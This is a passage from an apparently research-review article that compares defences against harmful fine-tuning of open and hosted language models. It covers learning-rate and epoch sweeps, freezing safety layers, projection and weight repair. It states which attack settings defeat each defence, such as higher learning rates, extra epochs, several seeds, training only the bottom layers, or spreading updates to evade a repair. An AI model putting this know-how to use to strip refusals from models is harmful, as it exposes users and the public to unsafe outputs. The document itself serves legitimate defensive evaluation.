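At a learning rate of 1e-5, LDIFS had a harmful score of 59.0, compared with 80.1 for the undefended model, an apparent gain of 21.1 points. But LDIFS solved only 5.4% of the maths problems, while the undefended model solved 23.1%. At 1e-7, the undefended model had a similar accuracy, 4.3%, and a harmful score of 52.8, so a provider satisfied with about 5% accuracy could have got a safer model by lowering the learning rate, without any defence. LDIFS needed a learning rate of 1e-3 to reach 14.1% accuracy. The undefended model reached 14.0% at 1e-6, with a harmful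 score 8.2 points lower than that of LDIFS at 1e-3.

Lisa keeps part of its safety advantage when compared with an undefended run of similar accuracy. At a learning rate of 1e-5, Lisa scores 64.4 (lower is safer) with 13.6% accuracy, while the undefended run at 1e-6 scores 70.3 with 14.0%. The gain is about 6 points, compared with almost 16 in a comparison at equal learning rates. At 1e-4, both models have 21.9% accuracy, and Lisa is 4.6 points safer.

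The table below shows the two kinds of comparison side by side, using undefended runs from both sweeps. Positive numbers mean the defended model was less harmful.

| Defended run | Accuracy | Gain at the same settings | Undefended run of similar accuracy | Gain at similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDIFS, 1e-5 | 5.4 | 21.1 | 1e-7, 20 epochs (4.3) | −6.2 |
| LDIFS, 1e-3 | 14.1 | 1.3 | 1e-6, 20 epochs (14.0) | −8.2 |
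| Lisa, 1e-5 | 13.6 | 15.7 | 1e-6, 20 epochs (14.0) | 5.9 |
| Lisa, 1e-4 | 21.9 | 4.6 | 1e-4, 20 epochs (21.9) | 4.6 |
| Vaccine, 1e-5 | 25.5 | 0.7 | 1e-4, 5 epochs (25.8) | −0.5 |
| Antidote, 1e-3 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 1e-4, 1 epoch (21.0) | 7.7 |

Antidote does best. At a learning rate of 1e-5, its model was both safer and more accurate than the undefended model at 1e-6, with a harmful score of 65.6 against 70.3 and an accuracy of 17.5% against 14.0%. No undefended run had an accuracy close to 17.5%, but linear interpolation between the undefended results at 1e-6 and 1e-5 gives a harmful score of about 74 at that accuracy. Antidote's gain at equal accuracy would therefore be roughly 8.5 points, compared with 14.5 at equal learning rates. At 1e-7, Antidote scores 0.7 points worse than plain fine-tuning.

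The film-review task, SST2, leads to a similar estimate. There Huang and colleagues varied the size of the dataset, which also varies the number of steps. With 1,000 examples, Antidote had a harmful score of 60.7 at 92.4% accuracy, and the undefended model scored 76.9 at 94.7%. Plain fine-tuning on only 100 examples reached 92.2% accuracy with a harmful score of 65.5. The advantage shrinks from 16.2 points to 4.8. (The smaller dataset also contained 20 harmful examples instead of 200, so the two runs differ in more than length.)

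Huang and colleagues remark that the low average harmfulness scores of Lisa and LDIFS come with a drastic loss of accuracy. They are less strict with their own method, Antidote. In the preprint's text, they report that Antidote lowers harmfulness by 6.56 points and accuracy by 0.38 points on average, but the averages in their table show larger drops of 9.16 and 3.46 points.

These comparisons are rough. Each harmful score comes from 1,000 test requests, so sampling alone could produce a difference of about 4 points between two runs, or somewhat less if both answered the same requests. Results also vary between training runs. The undefended model's accuracy was 26.5% after 10 epochs, 21.9% after 20 and 24.6% after 40, which suggests that a single run can easily be off by a few points. Lisa's advantage of 5 or 6 points is therefore only just distinguishable from noise, but the reversal for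 LDIFS at 1e-3 is probably real.

The comparison is also weak in the middle of the accuracy range, where it depends on a single undefended run at 1e-6. Huang and colleagues spaced their learning rates a factor of ten apart, and the undefended model went from partly trained to fully trained between 1e-6 and 1e-5. Two or three more undefended runs in that interval would have taken little compute and made the matched comparison much more reliable.

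A customer who wants the best available maths model has fewer choices. Antidote never got above 20.4% accuracy, and LDIFS never got above 14.1%. RepNoise, Vaccine and Lisa all reached at least 24%, but when they did, none was more than 4 points safer than an undefended run of similar accuracy.

### RepNoise inside and outside its main test range

Rosati and colleagues tested RepNoise on Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat, which was far safer to begin with. A classifier gave its answers an average harmfulness of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 or 10,000 purely harmful examples at three learning rates, and repeated this for several rival defences. The table shows some of the results, with the result for the smaller dataset first in each cell.

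| Defence | 3e-5 | 6e-5 | 8e-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 / 0.74 | 0.73 / 0.72 | 0.74 / 0.73 |
| Vaccine (ρ = 1) | 0.28 / 0.73 | 0.70 / 0.73 | 0.72 / 0.76 |
| Adversarial loss | 0.26 / 0.70 | 0.64 / 0.75 | 0.77 / 0.77 |
| Security Vectors | 0.07 / 0.08 | 0.23 / 0.37 | 0.52 / 0.66 |
| RepNoise | 0.08 / 0.12 | 0.10 / 0.13 | 0.11 / 0.12 |

Security Vectors is a defence for fine-tuning services. The provider trains an adapter on harmful data in advance and keeps it in place, frozen, during the customer's run. At a learning rate of 3e-5, it did slightly better than RepNoise. At 8e-5, harmfulness rose to 0.66 with the larger dataset, close to the 0.73 of a model with no defence, and RepNoise did better. Testing only at 3e-5 would therefore have reversed the ranking of the two methods.

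Vaccine and the adversarial loss, which is RepNoise without the term that turns harmful representations into noise, also made a clear difference only in the weakest setting. Each roughly halved harmfulness with 1,000 examples at a learning rate of 3e-5, but had almost no effect with 10,000 examples at the same rate. Making Vaccine's perturbation ten times larger (ρ = 10) did not help. The noise term seems to distinguish RepNoise from the methods that failed, at least at learning rates up to 8e-5.

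The change was even sharper when Rosati and colleagues trained the models for four epochs to continue 351 highly toxic passages and scored the continuations with Perspective, a toxicity classifier. The model defended with the adversarial loss scored 0.00 after training at 3e-5. Doubling the learning rate to 6e-5 removed all of the protection, raising the score to 0.77, slightly above the undefended model's 0.74. One would expect this sort of result from a flat safety basin with a steep edge, though Rosati and colleagues did not measure the basin. The model defended with RepNoise scored 0.05 at 6e-5 and 0.07 at 8e-5.

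On this evidence, Rosati and colleagues describe RepNoise as the only method they tested that gave consistent, significant resistance across all the attacks. In an appendix, however, RepNoise fails against stronger attacks, either at a learning rate of 3e-4 or at 8e-5 and above if the attacker trains for a second epoch. The outcome also varies with the random seed, which sets the order of the data and other chance elements of a run.

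These margins are small. A rate of 3e-4 is less than four times the highest rate in the main table, and a second epoch only doubles the number of steps. Rosati and colleagues judge a defence relative to the attacker's budget, and an attacker with the budget for one epoch on 10,000 examples very probably has enough for two. RepNoise does make an attack harder, but only modestly. The undefended model needed only 1,000 examples at 6e-5 to reach 0.73.

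The RepNoise team knew early on that the learning rate mattered. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, which shares several authors with the RepNoise paper, reports tests on Llama-2-7b-chat at rates of 1e-5, 5e-5, 8e-5 and 1e-4, and notes that a real attacker would probably vary the rate too. The team deserves credit for publishing the stronger attacks when many papers include none. But someone who reads only the main table will think the defence hardly weakens as the rate rises.

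### Antibody and Booster

In *Antibody*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) start from the weakness that these sweeps exposed. They point out that a hardening defence stays fixed after alignment, so it may lack the flexibility to handle many fine-tuning steps or a large learning rate. Their method, also called Antibody, therefore acts both before and during fine-tuning.

The first stage tries to put the model in a region where the harmful loss is flat. Let L_harm be the loss on harmful answers. The method measures how far this loss could fall if the weights moved by at most a distance ρ:

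L_sharp(θ) = L_harm(θ) − min L_harm(φ), over all φ with ‖φ − θ‖ ≤ ρ

If L_sharp is small, no short movement makes the model much better at harmful answers. In practice the program estimates the minimum with a single gradient step of length ρ. It then updates the model using

∇L_align + λ_t ∇L_sharp

where L_align is the loss on safe answers. It recalculates λ_t at every step, making it just large enough to guarantee a set decrease in L_sharp, or zero if the safe answers already produce that decrease. With a constant λ, the formula becomes the one in Booster. The hardening stages of the two methods are thus close relatives, and both look only one short step ahead.

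Antibody's second stage, which is new, runs during the customer's fine-tuning. It weights each example in a batch so that those that look harmful contribute less to the update and ordinary ones contribute more. Booster does nothing during fine-tuning, so when Nguyen and colleagues compare the two methods over 10 to 100 epochs, only Antibody is still intervening. An advantage for Antibody in long runs would therefore not show that its hardening lasts longer than Booster's. Only the first stage can help when a model's weights are open.

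Antibody's harmful score rises when the learning rate reaches 1e-4, which is not an extreme value, since Huang and colleagues used it as their default. There are mathematical reasons to expect some weakening at higher rates. Nguyen and colleagues analyse how one update changes the loss on a test example, assuming that flatness has made the harmful gradients negligible. Even then, their formula leaves a remainder that grows with the square of the learning rate, much like the second-order term in the safety loss. The assumption also covers only the start of fine-tuning, and a higher rate moves the model away from that point sooner.

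Nguyen and colleagues also varied the amount of GSM8K data, keeping the harmful share at 20%. Larger datasets improved accuracy but also made the models more harmful. The Antidote results, which come from a separate team, show the same trade-off throughout.

### Choices that remain with the authors

In all of these papers, the people who designed the defence also decided how to test it, including how to set up the rival methods. Huang and colleagues changed RepNoise's two coefficients to α = 0.1 and β = 0.001 because the original values made training unstable in their setup. With the new coefficients, RepNoise gave no protection at a learning rate of 1e-5, whereas Rosati and colleagues had found harmfulness of only 0.12 at 8e-5 with 10,000 harmful examples. The altered coefficients may not explain the difference, because the two tests also differ in the starting model, the number of epochs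 and the judge. But the Antidote table doesn't show whether RepNoise would also have failed with its original coefficients.

The comparison may have put LDIFS at a similar disadvantage. Huang and colleagues chose its penalty strength, 0.0001, from five values. The model reached 93% accuracy on film reviews but only 6% on maths at the default settings, so the penalty was probably much too strong for the harder task. They describe no adjustment of LDIFS for GSM8K, but for Antidote they lowered the share of pruned weights from 20% to 5%. On their default task, raising this share from 1% to 25% lowered the harmful score from 73.6 to 57.0 and accuracy from 95.0% to 80.1%. A fair comparison would have tuned each method's strength to the task, or plotted every method over its whole range of strengths.

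The range of learning rates is another choice, and the same rate can change models by quite different amounts. Huang and colleagues trained rank-256 LoRA adapters with a scaling constant of 4. Under the usual convention, the program multiplies the adapter's effect by 4/256, or about 0.016. This may be why their models still learned normally at 1e-3, a rate that would wreck many models under full fine-tuning. Their table therefore does not show that Antidote withstands a rate twelve times higher than the highest one in RepNoise's main table.

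Changing one setting at a time also leaves out combinations. The Antidote sweeps cover five learning rates at 20 epochs and five lengths at 1e-4, which is nine of the 25 settings in a full grid. The missing combinations matter because the result at one learning rate can depend on training length. RepNoise, for example, withstood one epoch at 8e-5 but failed after two. When Zloczower and colleagues ran their attacks for three epochs at the highest learning rate, the six defended versions of Llama-3.1 scored 0.515 to 0.527 on StrongREJECT, nearly the same as the undefended model's 0.528.

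Most of the sweeps also give a single number for each setting, with no indication of how much it would vary between runs. This is a particular problem near the point where a defence fails, because a small difference in training could decide whether it holds. If RepNoise can hold with one seed and fail with another, an attacker need only try a few seeds and keep the most harmful model. The relevant result for open weights is then the highest harmfulness over several runs, whereas the average would matter more to a provider who trains each customer's model once.

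## Controlled tests of frozen safety layers and protected subspaces

SPPFT, Safe LoRA, SaLoRA and AsFT each protect either a band of layers or a set of directions in a model. The main experiments on SPPFT, Safe LoRA and SaLoRA used a single learning rate and training length for each combination of model and data. These tests can show that a method works at one setting, but not where it stops working. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, came closer to finding where freezing layers stops working. They fine-tuned models on 5 to 100 harmful examples and compared each freeze with a freeze of equal size elsewhere in the model.

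### SPPFT on harmless and mixed data

Li, Yao and colleagues estimated a rough range for the safety layers from the gap that opens between the model's internal vectors for ordinary and malicious questions. They put every question into a template with the same ending, so the vectors at the last position start out identical and later differ only because of information from the question.

They then used the scaling test to adjust the range one layer at a time. Llama-2-7b-chat refused 169 of the 721 harmless questions with its weights unchanged. Scaling layers 9 to 14 raised the count to 237, and scaling layers 6 to 14 raised it to 297, but adding layer 5 lowered it to 189. The same procedure identified layers 6 to 12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 6 to 11 in gemma-2b-it and 11 to 15 in Phi-3-mini, counting from zero.

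Base models showed no such gap, and Li, Yao and colleagues conclude that alignment training creates the safety layers. But Lee and colleagues trained a linear classifier on internal vectors to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, and it did almost as well on base models (0.91 to 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) as on their aligned versions (0.95 to 0.98). The two teams used different measures and mostly different models, but it seems likely that base models already represent the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, and that alignment training mainly teaches them to refuse based on it.

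To test SPPFT, Li, Yao and colleagues fine-tuned four models on 1,000 harmless examples from a finance and general instruction dataset. Each run lasted three epochs at a batch size of 4, or 750 steps. The table gives the percentage of 520 malicious questions that each model answered.

| Model | Learning rate | Before training | Nothing frozen | Safety layers frozen | Scattered neurons frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
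| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1e-4 | 5.8 | 44.4 | 9.6 | 43.7 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 3e-4 | 1.4 | 10.6 | 2.9 | 12.7 |
| gemma-2b-it | 1e-4 | 3.3 | 18.3 | 5.6 | 17.7 |
| Phi-3-mini | 6e-4 | 0.8 | 40.0 | 7.1 | 38.5 |

Freezing the safety layers prevented most of the damage in all four models. It also did so in longer runs on two other datasets, neither of which contained harmful requests. In one, all 4,000 answers began with a phrase such as "Sure, the answer is", which trains a model to comply. Over 3,000 steps, the harmfulness rate rose by an average of 58 points with nothing frozen and 2.8 points with SPPFT. In the other, only prompts with a trigger phrase had answers of this kind, and the rate rose by an average of 57.9 points with nothing frozen and 4.4 points with SPPFT.

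The frozen models also seem to have learned their task, since their answers overlapped with reference answers about as much as those of the fully trained models. On the ordinary data, Llama-3 had a ROUGE-L score of 0.285 with the freeze and 0.277 without it. Llama-2 did slightly worse with the freeze, scoring 0.248 against 0.270.

The last column of the table shows the results of freezing individual safety-critical neurons, an older idea. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) had identified such neurons scattered through a model in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. Wei, Huang and colleagues found that freezing them did not stop fine-tuning from weakening safety, according to Li, Yao and colleagues, who repeated the test, freezing the same proportion of the model as SPPFT does. The models became about as harmful as with nothing frozen.

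Freezing a different block of layers didn't work either. In Llama-3, freezing layers 0 to 5 led to a harmfulness rate of 59.4% after training on the ordinary data, which is worse than freezing nothing. Freezing layers 13 to 31 gave 37.3%. That block has 19 layers and the safety band has only seven, so SPPFT can't work simply because it leaves fewer weights to train. On harmless data, the position of the frozen layers matters.

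In another test, Li, Yao and colleagues mixed harmful examples into the data. They used a learning rate of 1e-5, which is 30 times lower than Llama-2's rate in the other tests and 60 times lower than Phi-3's. The harmfulness rates are again in per cent.

| Harmful examples added to 1,000 ordinary ones | Llama-2, nothing frozen | Llama-2, SPPFT | Phi-3, nothing frozen | Phi-3, SPPFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
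| 50 | 26.0 | 7.9 | 59.4 | 8.1 |
| 100 | 53.7 | 25.6 | 90.7 | 23.3 |
| 200 | 93.5 | 68.3 | 98.8 | 78.8 |

SPPFT did better than Lisa in all these comparisons, and Li, Yao and colleagues present the results as a success. The results can also be used to estimate how much more harmful data it takes to make a model equally harmful when its safety layers are frozen. Llama-2 with SPPFT and 100 harmful examples was as harmful as unprotected Llama-2 with 50, so freezing the layers roughly doubled the amount needed. For Phi-3, interpolating between the reported results gives a factor of a little over three.

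The number of updates rose only from about 790 to 900 across these runs, so the growing damage must come mainly from the harmful examples and not from longer training. The effect of the learning rate is unknown because Li, Yao and colleagues changed the rate and the type of data together, and didn't vary the rate or the number of epochs for any one dataset. We can't tell from their results how well SPPFT would protect Llama-2 against the same mixtures at 3e-4.

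### Safe LoRA, SaLoRA and AsFT

Hsu and colleagues tested Safe LoRA on harmful, mixed and harmless data. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat for five epochs on 100 harmful examples at a learning rate of 5e-5 raised its attack success rate from 3.0% to 95.8%. Projecting every layer's update returned the rate to 3.0%. The model's score for general conversation, which had fallen from 6.31 to 4.54, rose to 6.34, as one would expect if the projection had removed nearly the whole effect of fine-tuning. This is a good result when the data is purely harmful, but it doesn't show that the projection can separate harmful changes from useful ones.

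A mixture of 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples is a better test of whether Safe LoRA preserves what a model learns in fine-tuning. Hsu and colleagues projected only seven layers, about 11% of the total, and attack success fell from 45.5% to 8.8%. The summary score (overlap with reference summaries) was 49.8%, compared with 50.7% for plain LoRA and 34% before training, so Safe LoRA kept nearly all of the improvement at this setting.

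Llama-3-8B-Instruct kept refusing harmful requests under the settings that had made Llama-2 unsafe, so Hsu and colleagues trained it on the 100 harmful examples at a learning rate of 1e-3, twenty times higher. The attack success rate was then 94.9% with plain LoRA and 6.4% with Safe LoRA. At the lower rate, both versions would have looked safe, and the comparison would have been a weak test of the defence.

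Hsu and colleagues ran into the same problem with Alpaca, the large harmless dataset. For Llama-2, attack success was 86.7% with plain LoRA and 6.7% with Safe LoRA. Llama-3 became only about three points more harmful at a suitable learning rate, and a higher rate damaged its general ability too much for ordinary use, so they left it out of their Alpaca results. They explain this decision openly, but it means that their Alpaca table covers only the model that clearly needed a defence. This informal trial of different rates is the closest their main experiments come to a learning-rate sweep.

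Li, Si and colleagues tested SaLoRA mainly on Alpaca, training for one epoch at a learning rate of 2e-4 with a batch size of 16, or roughly 3,100 steps. They computed the protected directions from 70% of AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests, and tested on the other 30%. With rank-16 adapters, Llama Guard 3 classified 23.7% of Llama-2's answers as unsafe after plain LoRA, 15.7% after Safe LoRA and 3.5% after SaLoRA. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 11.7%, 8.5% and 2.9%. Requests from a different source might have been a harder test, since the protected directions and the test requests came from the same list.

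In a separate experiment, Li, Si and colleagues measured accuracy and safety on the same models. They trained Llama-2 on 15,000 commonsense questions. At rank 16, SaLoRA reached 62.9% accuracy with no unsafe answers, while plain LoRA reached 59.2% with 7.8% unsafe answers, so SaLoRA's safety can't be explained by a failure to learn. However, the adapter's starting point had to be computed from the task data, and without that SaLoRA learned less than plain LoRA. Li, Si and colleagues suggest that the fixed matrix interferes with the gradients and slows training. The tests varied the adapter's rank but not the learning rate or the number of epochs, so they don't cover a user who raises either to compensate. The training data was all harmless, so the results also don't show how SaLoRA copes with harmful examples.

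Yang and colleagues report that AsFT achieves lower harmful scores and higher accuracy than existing methods, and they credit this to keeping updates inside a narrow safety basin. There is some reason to expect its penalty to hold up in longer runs, because the penalty grows with the part of the update outside the alignment direction. That part should stop growing once the gradient of the penalty balances the gradient of the task loss. More steps would then bring the model closer to the balance point without moving it. But the balance point depends on the penalty strength λ, and a λ large enough for safety may prevent the model from learning some tasks, as LDIFS did with school maths.

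### Frozen layers against purely harmful data

Lee and colleagues trained on harmful examples alone, whereas the original tests of SPPFT used data with at most one harmful example in six. They say that SPPFT was evaluated only on backdoor and ordinary data, but it was also tested on mixtures. Their six models came from four families: Llama-3.1-8B, Tulu-3-8B, two sizes of OLMo-2, Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-1.5-9B. They used rank-16 LoRA on the attention matrices, a learning rate of 2e-4, a batch size of 4 and three epochs, and ran each condition with three random seeds.

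The main measure was the share of harmful requests that the model explicitly refused in coherent language. Llama Guard 3 also classified each answer as safe or unsafe. The refusal and unsafe rates don't always add up to 100%, because an answer can be neither a refusal nor harmful.

Lee and colleagues chose which layers to freeze by finding where they could restore refusal in an attacked model. They ran the original and attacked models side by side on the same text and, at one layer, replaced the attacked model's internal state with the original's for every word it generated. In Llama-3.1-8B trained on 100 harmful examples, replacing the state at layer 12 restored refusal for at most 5% of requests, while replacing it at layer 15 restored refusal for 77% to 91%. They define the recovery layer as the earliest tested layer at which refusal returns to at least half of its maximum. As a check,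 they inserted the original model's state for an unrelated harmless prompt, which restored almost no refusals.

If the damage happened in the layers up to the recovery layer, freezing all of them should have prevented it. Lee and colleagues therefore froze every layer up to roughly that depth and trained each model again on 100 harmful examples. As a control, called the matched freeze, they froze the same number of layers at the other end of the model to test whether any benefit comes from the position of the frozen layers or from having fewer weights to train. The table gives the ranges across the three seeds, in per cent.

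| Model | Frozen layers | Refusals with freeze | Unsafe, nothing frozen | Unsafe with freeze | Unsafe with matched freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–17 of 32 | 0–1 | 94–98 | 89–92 | 96–97 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0–15 of 32 | 0–3 | 89–94 | 53–74 | 89–92 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0–16 of 32 | 0–2 | 84–94 | 49–72 | 84–88 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0–20 of 40 | 0–1 | 89–95 | 23–63 | 89–96 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0–31 of 48 | 0 | 92–98 | 65–84 | 77–89 |
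| Yi-1.5-9B | 0–39 of 48 | 0–1 | 87–96 | 70–86 | 92–97 |

Before the attack, all six models refused more than 90% of the requests. Afterwards, they refused almost none, even with half or more of their layers frozen.

Unsafe rates, however, were lower with the freeze in every model, and the matched freeze produced almost none of this improvement. Across the six models, 30% of the answers after a freeze were neither explicit refusals nor unsafe, compared with 7% after the unrestricted attack. Most of these answers were fluent, and two thirds included a legal or ethical warning. A typical one repeated the request and added that the act was illegal. Freezing therefore helped, substantially for OLMo-2-13B, but the models still gave unsafe answers to between a quarter and nine tenths of harmful requests, so a provider could hardly rely on it.

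Lee and colleagues also tested SPPFT as published, with full fine-tuning and the same layers frozen in the same four models. With 100 harmful examples and a learning rate of 2e-5, final refusal rates were between 0% and 19%. Freezing those layers did not reliably preserve more refusals than freezing the same number of higher layers in any of the four models. In Llama-2-7b-chat, freezing the higher layers preserved slightly more, with refusal rates of 5% to 14% against 0% to 10%. The position of the frozen layers had made a large difference on harmless data, but it made almost none here.

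The two sets of results are compatible. Training on harmless data doesn't directly teach the model to answer harmful requests, so any loss of refusal is a side effect, which freezing the right layers might well prevent. Training on harmful answers directly teaches the model to stop refusing. If the frozen layers block one way of doing this, training will keep changing the other layers until the model produces harmful answers, much as in the earlier three-layer example.

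### Where the damage goes

Lee and colleagues looked for such a shift by repeating the side-by-side experiment on Llama-3.1-8B with layers 0 to 17 frozen. The recovery layer moved from 15 to 27 or 28. Replacing the internal state at layers 18, 21 or 24 no longer restored refusal, although it had done so almost completely after the unrestricted attack.

Part of this shift is automatic. The frozen layers are the same in both models, so exchanging their states changes nothing, and the recovery layer has to lie somewhere above 17, though not necessarily ten layers above. In the other five models, the recovery layer moved to between two and nine layers above the frozen band. When Lee and colleagues froze only layers 0 to 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, it stayed at 15. The shift came with larger changes to the unfrozen weights. As they froze more layers, the total size of the update fell to 55% of its unrestricted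 value, but the average change in each unfrozen matrix rose to 157% of its unrestricted value.

They also ran the exchange in reverse, inserting the attacked model's state into the original Llama-3.1-8B. At layers 28, 30 and 31, this stopped the original model from refusing anything. Inserting a state from a harmlessly fine-tuned model left refusal at 70% to 85%. So the upper layers of the attacked model do seem to carry the damage, and the loss of refusal isn't merely an effect of inserting another model's vectors.

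Training only the bottom four layers was enough to reduce refusal to 32% or less in all six models, and at least half of the answers were unsafe. A defence that freezes middle layers but leaves the bottom four trainable is therefore open to the same kind of damage. OLMo-2-13B was an exception when only the last layer was trained. It still refused at least 90% of requests and gave no unsafe answers. Freezing all but the last layer might be a workable defence for that model, if a single layer can learn the customer's task.

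### More examples also mean more updates

Freezing worked better with fewer harmful examples. With nothing frozen, Llama-3.1-8B lost nearly all its refusals after training on just five harmful examples. With layers 0 to 17 frozen, it still refused 91% to 96% of requests, about as many as before training, while with the matched freeze it refused only 16% to 24%. With layers 0 to 17 frozen, refusals stayed high at ten examples but had collapsed by 25.

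The limit differed between models. At 25 examples, OLMo-2-7B kept 95% to 98% of its refusals with the freeze, Qwen2.5-14B kept 33% to 60% and Tulu-3-8B kept 21% to 52%. At ten examples, the matched freeze worked nearly as well as the freeze in Yi-1.5-9B, so position can't explain the result. OLMo-2-13B resisted the attack at five and ten examples even with nothing frozen, so those runs can't show whether the freeze helps.

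Lee and colleagues describe these limits in terms of the number of harmful examples. But every run lasted three epochs at a batch size of 4, so larger datasets also meant more optimizer updates. If the program uses the last, incomplete batch of each epoch, 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 examples give about 6, 9, 21, 39 and 75 updates. For Llama-3.1-8B, one could equally say that the freeze held for nine updates and had failed by 21. Because the number of examples and the number of updates are confounded, these runs can't show which of them mattered.

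Separating the effect of more examples from the effect of more updates would take little compute. Training on ten examples for seven epochs also takes 21 updates, so if the freeze still preserved safety in that run, it would show that the additional examples caused the collapse. One could also stop a run on 100 examples after nine updates. Lee and colleagues never varied the learning rate or the number of epochs in their freezing tests. The freeze might have held at 25 examples with a lower learning rate, or failed at five with a higher one.

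One of their experiments partly separates the two. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100 examples each time and changed only how many were harmful, so every run took 75 updates. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the model refused after training.

| Harmful examples out of 100 | Nothing frozen | Layers 0–17 frozen | Matched freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0–10 | 74–92 | 2–6 |
| 15 | 0–2 | 8–14 | 0–2 |
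| 35 | 0–2 | 0–4 | 0–2 |

With five harmful examples, the freeze held for 75 updates, although it had failed by update 21 when all the data was harmful. The total number of updates therefore can't explain the failure, but the number of updates containing harmful data still could. Over three epochs, five examples can appear in at most 15 updates, and fifteen examples in at most 45. Ruling this out would require training on the same five examples for many more epochs.

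### Accidental contamination

Freezing is most useful when a few harmful examples get into an otherwise ordinary dataset by accident. In the run with five harmful examples out of 100, the model trained with freezing still learned most of its task. Its prediction loss on new task examples fell from 1.94 to between 1.52 and 1.56, compared with 1.44 to 1.53 when nothing was frozen. Llama Guard classified 4% or 5% of answers as unsafe before training, 8% to 16% after training with freezing, and 78% to 94% after training without it.

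Lee and colleagues conclude that the freeze protects a customer whose data is accidentally a few per cent harmful, but does not protect against someone who can choose the percentage. Their evidence that it works in the accidental case comes from datasets of 100 examples. In a dataset of 10,000, 5% is 500 harmful examples, five times the most in any of their runs. If the absolute number matters, the percentage of harmful data the freeze can tolerate would shrink as datasets grow.

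In the mixed-data test by Li, Yao and colleagues, models fine-tuned with SPPFT had harmfulness rates of only about 8% when 50 of the 1,050 training examples were harmful. Lee and colleagues found that 25 harmful examples, with no ordinary data mixed in, made the freeze fail in Llama-3.1-8B. Dilution seems to help, though the much lower learning rate in the SPPFT test could account for some of the difference. Someone would need to test a large dataset with a small harmful share at the learning rates customers actually use.

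### Removing directions from a finished update

Lee and colleagues also studied a repair that acts on the weights after training. Any update to a weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple parts,

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σ₁₆u₁₆v₁₆ᵀ

where each u and v is a direction of length one and the σ values give the sizes of the parts, largest first. A rank-16 adapter has at most 16 such parts. The repair deletes the two largest from every matrix. This could work if harmful fine-tuning concentrates most of its effect in a few directions.

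After short runs on the attention matrices, the repair restored refusal to between 76% and 100% in four models, while deleting two parts at random never restored more than 26%. But the random parts were usually smaller, so this control doesn't show that the directions themselves were special.

Ordinary changes to training then weakened the repair in Llama-3.1-8B. Lee and colleagues measure relative repair, the refusal rate after repair divided by the original model's rate. Relative repair was 0.99 after three epochs of training on the attention matrices. Training all seven kinds of weight matrix in each layer reduced it to 0.74, and extending that run from three epochs to eight reduced it to 0.35. (The appendix figures show that the eight-epoch run also trained all seven kinds, though the main text can give the impression that the longer run alone caused the fall from 0.99 to 0.35.) The next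 table shows the decline. Every run used 100 harmful examples, and the results are averages over three seeds.

| Epochs | Updates | Average size of update | Share of squared size in the top two parts | Refusals after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0.202 | 50.4% | 85% |
| 2 | 50 | 0.323 | 54.8% | 79% |
| 3 | 75 | 0.465 | 59.0% | 71% |
| 5 | 125 | 0.614 | 60.1% | 41% |
| 8 | 200 | 0.697 | 60.5% | 34% |

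These runs vary only the training length, so they are the clearest evidence in the paper that whether a defence works can depend on how long the model is trained. A defender who tested only the one-epoch model would have reported that the repair restored nearly all refusals. After seven more epochs, or 175 updates, the repair failed for most requests, even though nobody had designed an attack against it.

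The decline is consistent with growth in the whole update, even though the two largest parts made up a growing share of it. The size of what remains after the repair is roughly the size of the update times the square root of the share left over, which is about 0.14 after one epoch and 0.44 after eight. By then, the leftover part was more than twice as large as the entire update that had removed refusal after one epoch. The calculation is approximate because it uses averages over many matrices, but it fits the earlier argument about distance from the starting weights.

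An attacker who knew about the repair could defeat it completely by training the model not to rely on a few large directions. Lee and colleagues also tried to build a detector to warn providers when the repair would fail. When set to raise false alarms on at most 5% of harmless fine-tunes, it caught only 3 of 14 failures. Ten of the 11 it missed were ordinary runs with no attempt at evasion.

In a final experiment, Lee and colleagues applied a projection method modelled on Safe LoRA to attacked versions of Llama-3.1-8B, and compared it with shrinking each update to the same size without changing its direction. After a five-epoch attack on all seven matrices, projecting every layer restored refusal to between 88% and 96%, and shrinking restored it to between 48% and 78%. After a three-epoch attack on the attention matrices, projection restored it to between 80% and 94%, and shrinking to between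 28% and 70%. The alignment directions therefore contribute something, but projection left only 8% to 17% of the update's original size, and a good part of its success came from undoing most of the training. Against the two attacks designed to evade the other repair, shrinking worked as well as projection.

Projecting fewer layers preserved more of the update but restored less safety. With a similarity threshold of 0.5, the method restored at most 4% of refusals after either ordinary attack. Hsu and colleagues had already gotten good results on Llama-2 with a threshold of 0.35, which selects even fewer layers. The right threshold evidently depends on the model and the training run, so a provider who doesn't know how much harmful data a customer has uploaded would have trouble choosing it.

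Undoing most of a purely harmful update loses nothing useful, but undoing most of a customer's adapter can also remove what it learned about the customer's task. Lee and colleagues measured how much task improvement remained in nine mixed adapters after deleting only as many of the largest parts as needed to restore refusal. The repaired models kept 98% of the improvement in prediction loss on reference answers, but only 28% of the improvement in overlap with the reference text when they wrote their own answers.

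## Longer runs: what happens after the published stopping point

The weight repair that Lee and colleagues studied on one model mostly worked after one epoch of harmful training and mostly failed after eight. Zloczower and colleagues ran a similar check on six hardening defences and four models. They continued the same harmful fine-tuning for three epochs and measured the damage along the way.

### Six defences under the same attack

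The experiment covered Vaccine, Booster, CTRAP, SDD and two methods not yet described, VAA (vulnerability-aware alignment) and SAM-unlearning. VAA starts with a trial run of harmful fine-tuning to find which safety examples the model forgets. It then counts those examples more heavily in alignment training, while perturbing the model's weights. SAM-unlearning trains a model not to give unwanted answers and favours solutions that still work when the weights shift slightly. Its inventors built it to remove hazardous biological knowledge, so Zloczower and colleagues had to adapt it to refusals.

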